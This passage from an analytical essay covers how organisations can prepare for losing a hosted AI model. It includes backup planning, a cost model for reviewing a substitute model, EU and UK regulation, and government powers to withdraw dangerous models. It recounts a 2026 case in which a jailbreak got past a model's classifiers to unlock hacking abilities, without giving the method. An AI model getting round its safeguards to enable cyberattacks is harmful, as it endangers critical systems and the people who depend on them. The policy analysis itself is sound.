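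A team should store its prompts and guardrail thresholds separately for each model, outside the provider's systems. The shop's router could then load the right prompt, thresholds and blocked phrases whenever it switches. Verint found that Qwen3-32B didn't reliably produce the required output format until staff added examples to the prompt. A team that has saved such a fix can apply it at once instead of having to find it while customers wait. Saved settings also make it safer to return to the old model. However, staff have to maintain both sets of settings. If the shop shortens its refund period from thirty days to twenty-one and doesn't update the backup's prompt, the backup will go on granting refunds under the old rule.

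Backups can also fail because an access key has expired or a rate limit is far below normal traffic. A realistic rehearsal of the switch reveals these problems. In the ContinuityBench work, the software crashed only when 100 conversations moved at once, so a trial with one message would have missed the fault. Kim warns against treating support for several providers as evidence of resilience, because projects that already had an abstraction layer migrated just as late as the others. Rehearsals expose some customers to a less familiar model. An organisation can limit this by continuously sending the backup a small share of ordinary work, which also helps reviewers learn its typical mistakes.

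The last preparation is a reduced mode in which the substitute has fewer permissions. The shop's agent might look up orders and draft refunds while staff approve every payment. Refunds would take longer and staff would have more work, but an unforeseen mistake could do less damage. The nearest evidence comes from *SOCpilot*, where a fixed program removed unapproved actions without losing useful ones. A small organisation that can make only two of the six preparations should probably choose the inventory and the reduced mode, because neither requires it to guess how a substitute will fail.

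### Whether to run, review or pause

After a cutoff, an organisation has to decide whether a substitute is good enough to use. Suppose a large company's service handles 10,000 tasks a day and is worth $80,000 a day, and each serious error costs $20,000. The old model makes a serious error in 0.01% of tasks and the substitute in 0.05%. Human review costs $40,000 a day and catches 80% of errors.

| Choice | Serious errors that get through each day | Loss from errors | Cost of review | Daily result |
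|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no review | 1 | $20,000 | $0 | +$60,000 |
| Substitute, no review | 5 | $100,000 | $0 | −$20,000 |
| Substitute with review | 1 | $20,000 | $40,000 | +$20,000 |
| Pause | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The company should pause rather than run the substitute unchecked, but running it with review is better still. If p is the error rate, the daily results are:

- without review: 80,000 − (10,000 × 20,000 × p)
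- with review: 80,000 − 40,000 − (0.2 × 10,000 × 20,000 × p)

The results with and without review are equal when p is 0.025%, and the result with review falls to zero when p is 0.1%. The company should therefore run without review below 0.025%, run with review between 0.025% and 0.1%, and pause above 0.1%.

Whether to run the substitute or pause depends heavily on how many errors reviewers catch. If they keep looking for the old model's mistakes and catch only 20% of the substitute's, four errors a day get through and the company loses $40,000 a day, which is worse than running the substitute with no review. At an error rate of 0.05%, reviewers have to catch more than 60% of errors before running the substitute is better than pausing.

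After a sudden switch, companies rarely know how often a substitute model makes serious errors, and small tests can't reveal it. A company needs about 3,000 test cases in a row without a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 12,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.025%. The cases must also resemble real use, including attacks by people looking for the new model's weaknesses.

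A quiet first day of live operation proves little, because a serious error such as a wrong refund may surface weeks later. If every serious error came to light the same day, live operation would provide evidence faster. A service with an error rate of 0.01% has no serious errors on about 37% of days, compared with fewer than 1% of days at 0.05%, so a quiet day would then suggest the lower rate. It is safer to start with review and few permissions, then reduce review and add permissions as checked results accumulate.

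This calculation counts only the company's own costs. An error may harm a customer far more than it costs the company, which is a reason to pause sooner. Pausing can also do harm, for example if a hospital uses the service to decide which patients to see first.

### A second provider or an open-weight backup

The same figures give a rough value for keeping a tested backup with a second provider. Tursio, the search-tool company, needed about two weeks to adapt its prompts to a new model. If an unprepared company pauses for 14 days after a cutoff and a prepared one pauses for one day, the backup saves 13 days. Those days are worth $260,000 if the substitute needs review, or $780,000 if tests have shown it is as reliable as the old model.

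If the backup costs $100,000 a year to test and maintain, it pays for itself only if the yearly chance of such a cutoff is above about 38% in the first case or 13% in the second. Nobody has published a dependable estimate of that chance. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* calls reliance on a single model "a fatal liability" and urges boards to pay for backups despite the expense. Gartner, which sells advice to such boards, gives neither a probability nor a price. A company that expects a long cutoff once in twenty years, or about a 5% chance each year, could reasonably decline to pay for a backup.

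Model retirements strengthen the case for a second provider. Verint has had to replace models roughly every 12 months. A company in its position must keep testing alternatives anyway, so only part of the $100,000 is an extra cost. A backup also helps during ordinary outages, which are much more common than government orders.

Another model from the same provider is cheaper to keep ready. Gartner thinks this kind of backup is rarely enough for critical work, but many developers moved from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 in less than a day. It doesn't help a customer who loses the whole account, however. Forrester thinks abandoning American providers for foreign ones is a mistake, but suggests exploring them as backups. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* warns that customers who use Zhipu's own cloud service expose their data to the Chinese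 government under Chinese intelligence law.

An open-weight model on the organisation's own machines avoids that exposure, and no provider can switch it off. Verint chose an open-weight model as its main replacement partly because it was cheap and available in every region it needed. But dedicated machines can be too expensive. Verint's internal review had ruled out other models because of what it would have cost to run them on such machines outside the United States.

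The main argument against open weights is the loss of the provider's safeguards. That loss may be acceptable for the refund agent, because the shop can cap payments in its own code and restrict what the agent discusses. A general-purpose assistant that strangers can ask about anything needs those safeguards much more. For that kind of service, an organisation that can't build its own filters and staff a monitoring team would be safer with a second provider.

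### Provider duties and the law

Providers could make preparation easier without keeping old models on sale indefinitely. Kim suggests putting retirement warnings in the model's responses and in the customer's software logs instead of relying on email. Longer notice also makes late migrations less common, and Kim argues that providers would lose few customers by giving it, since so few projects change provider. Notice policies don't help when a government acts without warning, and Forrester points out that the law might even forbid a provider to warn its customers.

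Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, which makes it possible to run an old model again, for example to investigate past harm. A provider could go further and let customers run their safety tests on a retired model for a limited time. If the provider withdrew a model because it considered it dangerous, it could run the customers' tests itself and return only the results.

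Financial companies in the European Union already have a legal duty to prepare for losing a technology provider. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires them to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. For services that support critical or important functions, they also need tested exit plans and contracts that provide for a transition period. A hosted model that a bank relies on for important work almost certainly counts as such a service. But a contract can't oblige a provider to keep serving a customer when a government order forbids it.

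The Act also lets EU supervisors oversee critical technology suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on it, although banks can access their models through those clouds.

Britain has a similar system for suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025 and require suppliers to test their resilience and plan for the end of a service, but only after the Treasury designates them. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury hadn't designated any suppliers and urged it to do so by the end of the year. British banks must meanwhile set limits on how long an important service may be disrupted and show that they can stay within them.

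The EU AI Act affects the choice of substitute for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers. Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system may have to put it through a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A company that included its backup model in the first assessment would therefore have a better case for switching quickly. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for such uses. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so none of these three regimes would require the shop to prepare.

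### Withdrawal as a safety measure

A provider can withdraw a hosted model everywhere within hours, much faster than a carmaker can recall a car. This is valuable when a model turns out to be dangerous, but withdrawing it is disruptive when many users depend on it. During the heparin crisis, the FDA held back a wider recall until it knew whether another supplier could meet demand. A government would have a similar reason to hesitate to order the withdrawal of a model that hospitals and banks relied on, and the provider would also lose revenue.

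Withdrawing a model over a mistaken alarm can do a lot of harm. If 1,000 services like the one in the example all moved to the substitute without review, they would make about 4,000 additional serious errors a day. If the original model was safe after all, the withdrawal would have caused those errors without preventing any harm. Tested backups reduce this harm, so a government whose industries have them can justify acting on weaker evidence.

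The US government had an argument for acting quickly in June 2026 because the warning came from Amazon, which, as one of Anthropic's largest investors, had a financial reason not to exaggerate. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak on 11 June. The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix it or withdraw the models.

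Relations between Anthropic and the government were already strained. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic told them that the lab had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

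The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials say Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the model's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call had included no details.

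Officials who believed the warning had good reason to act before they could check it, since a successful attack on a power grid, unlike a suspension, can't be undone. That reasoning supports a short suspension better than it supports 18 days of controls, because within three days Anthropic and outside security experts were arguing that other available models could do the same things.

A narrower order might have been enough. Anthropic could perhaps have widened the rule that sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and kept Fable 5 running for everything else. But the jailbreak worked by getting past Fable 5's classifiers, so officials might not have trusted those classifiers.

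### What the suspension cost defenders

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter objecting that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who led the effort, argued that the code Fable 5 wrote to demonstrate a flaw also helps security teams protect their systems. He told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

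The letter's two main claims are in tension. If GPT-5.5 and other models could do what Fable 5 did, defenders lost little because they could use those instead. If Fable 5 was much better, it would also have helped an attacker who got past its safeguards. The letter's objection is stronger for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to vetted partners. Withdrawing it took a tool from defenders and did little against ordinary criminals, who never had it. The withdrawal could still have protected against a partner passing access to a hostile government, which was one of the officials' worries.

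Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in roughly eight weeks with Mythos Preview, the previous version. As a rough indication of what was at stake, two weeks of work at that rate would uncover about 2,500 flaws.

The actual loss was probably much smaller. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that some partners could still use Mythos Preview, and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that it still had access. Those partners lost only the improvement from Preview to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days before the order. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone fixes it. No published count shows how many flaws the suspension left undiscovered, or whether attackers used any of them. The first group of partners regained access on 26 June. The others, many of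 them overseas, had to wait longer.

### Who should be able to withdraw a model

The June order relied on export law rather than the transparent legal process that Anthropic had called for. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two departures from past practice. The Commerce Department treated a model itself as controlled technology and remote use of the model as an export. The department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

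The law firm found some factual basis for the fear that foreign military intelligence might use the models, but no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Legal researcher Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". This legal uncertainty also harms safety, because a court could strike down an improvised order even when the danger is real.

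The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares Anthropic's proposed law to aircraft testing, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator could not block a release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the government could act under Anthropic's draft only if a model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. That threshold defines how much harm justifies action, but it wouldn't have settled the June dispute, which was about whether the jailbreak could cause serious harm at all. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high threshold.

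Members of Congress have proposed several versions of the power to withdraw a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Slowing a system could give customers time to switch to another, but would also leave a dangerous model partly available.

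*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under which companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. The Senate talks on the draft had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December there were three other serious proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. Checking models before release would spare customers some cutoffs, because nobody depends on a model that isn't yet on sale. But these checks can't replace the power to withdraw a model, since people also find faults after release, as Amazon's researchers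 did.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and its AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over such models. A dialogue gives the provider a chance to answer the evidence, but it may be too slow if attackers are already using a jailbreak. A law could allow an immediate suspension that expires after a few days unless the government shows its evidence to a court or an independent testing body. It could also let vetted defenders keep access during the suspension.

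No government can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If the US government found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 dangerous, for example, it could order American hosting companies to stop offering it, but copies would keep running on private machines around the world. Organisations that adopt open-weight models to protect themselves from a mistaken cutoff also make a justified withdrawal less effective.
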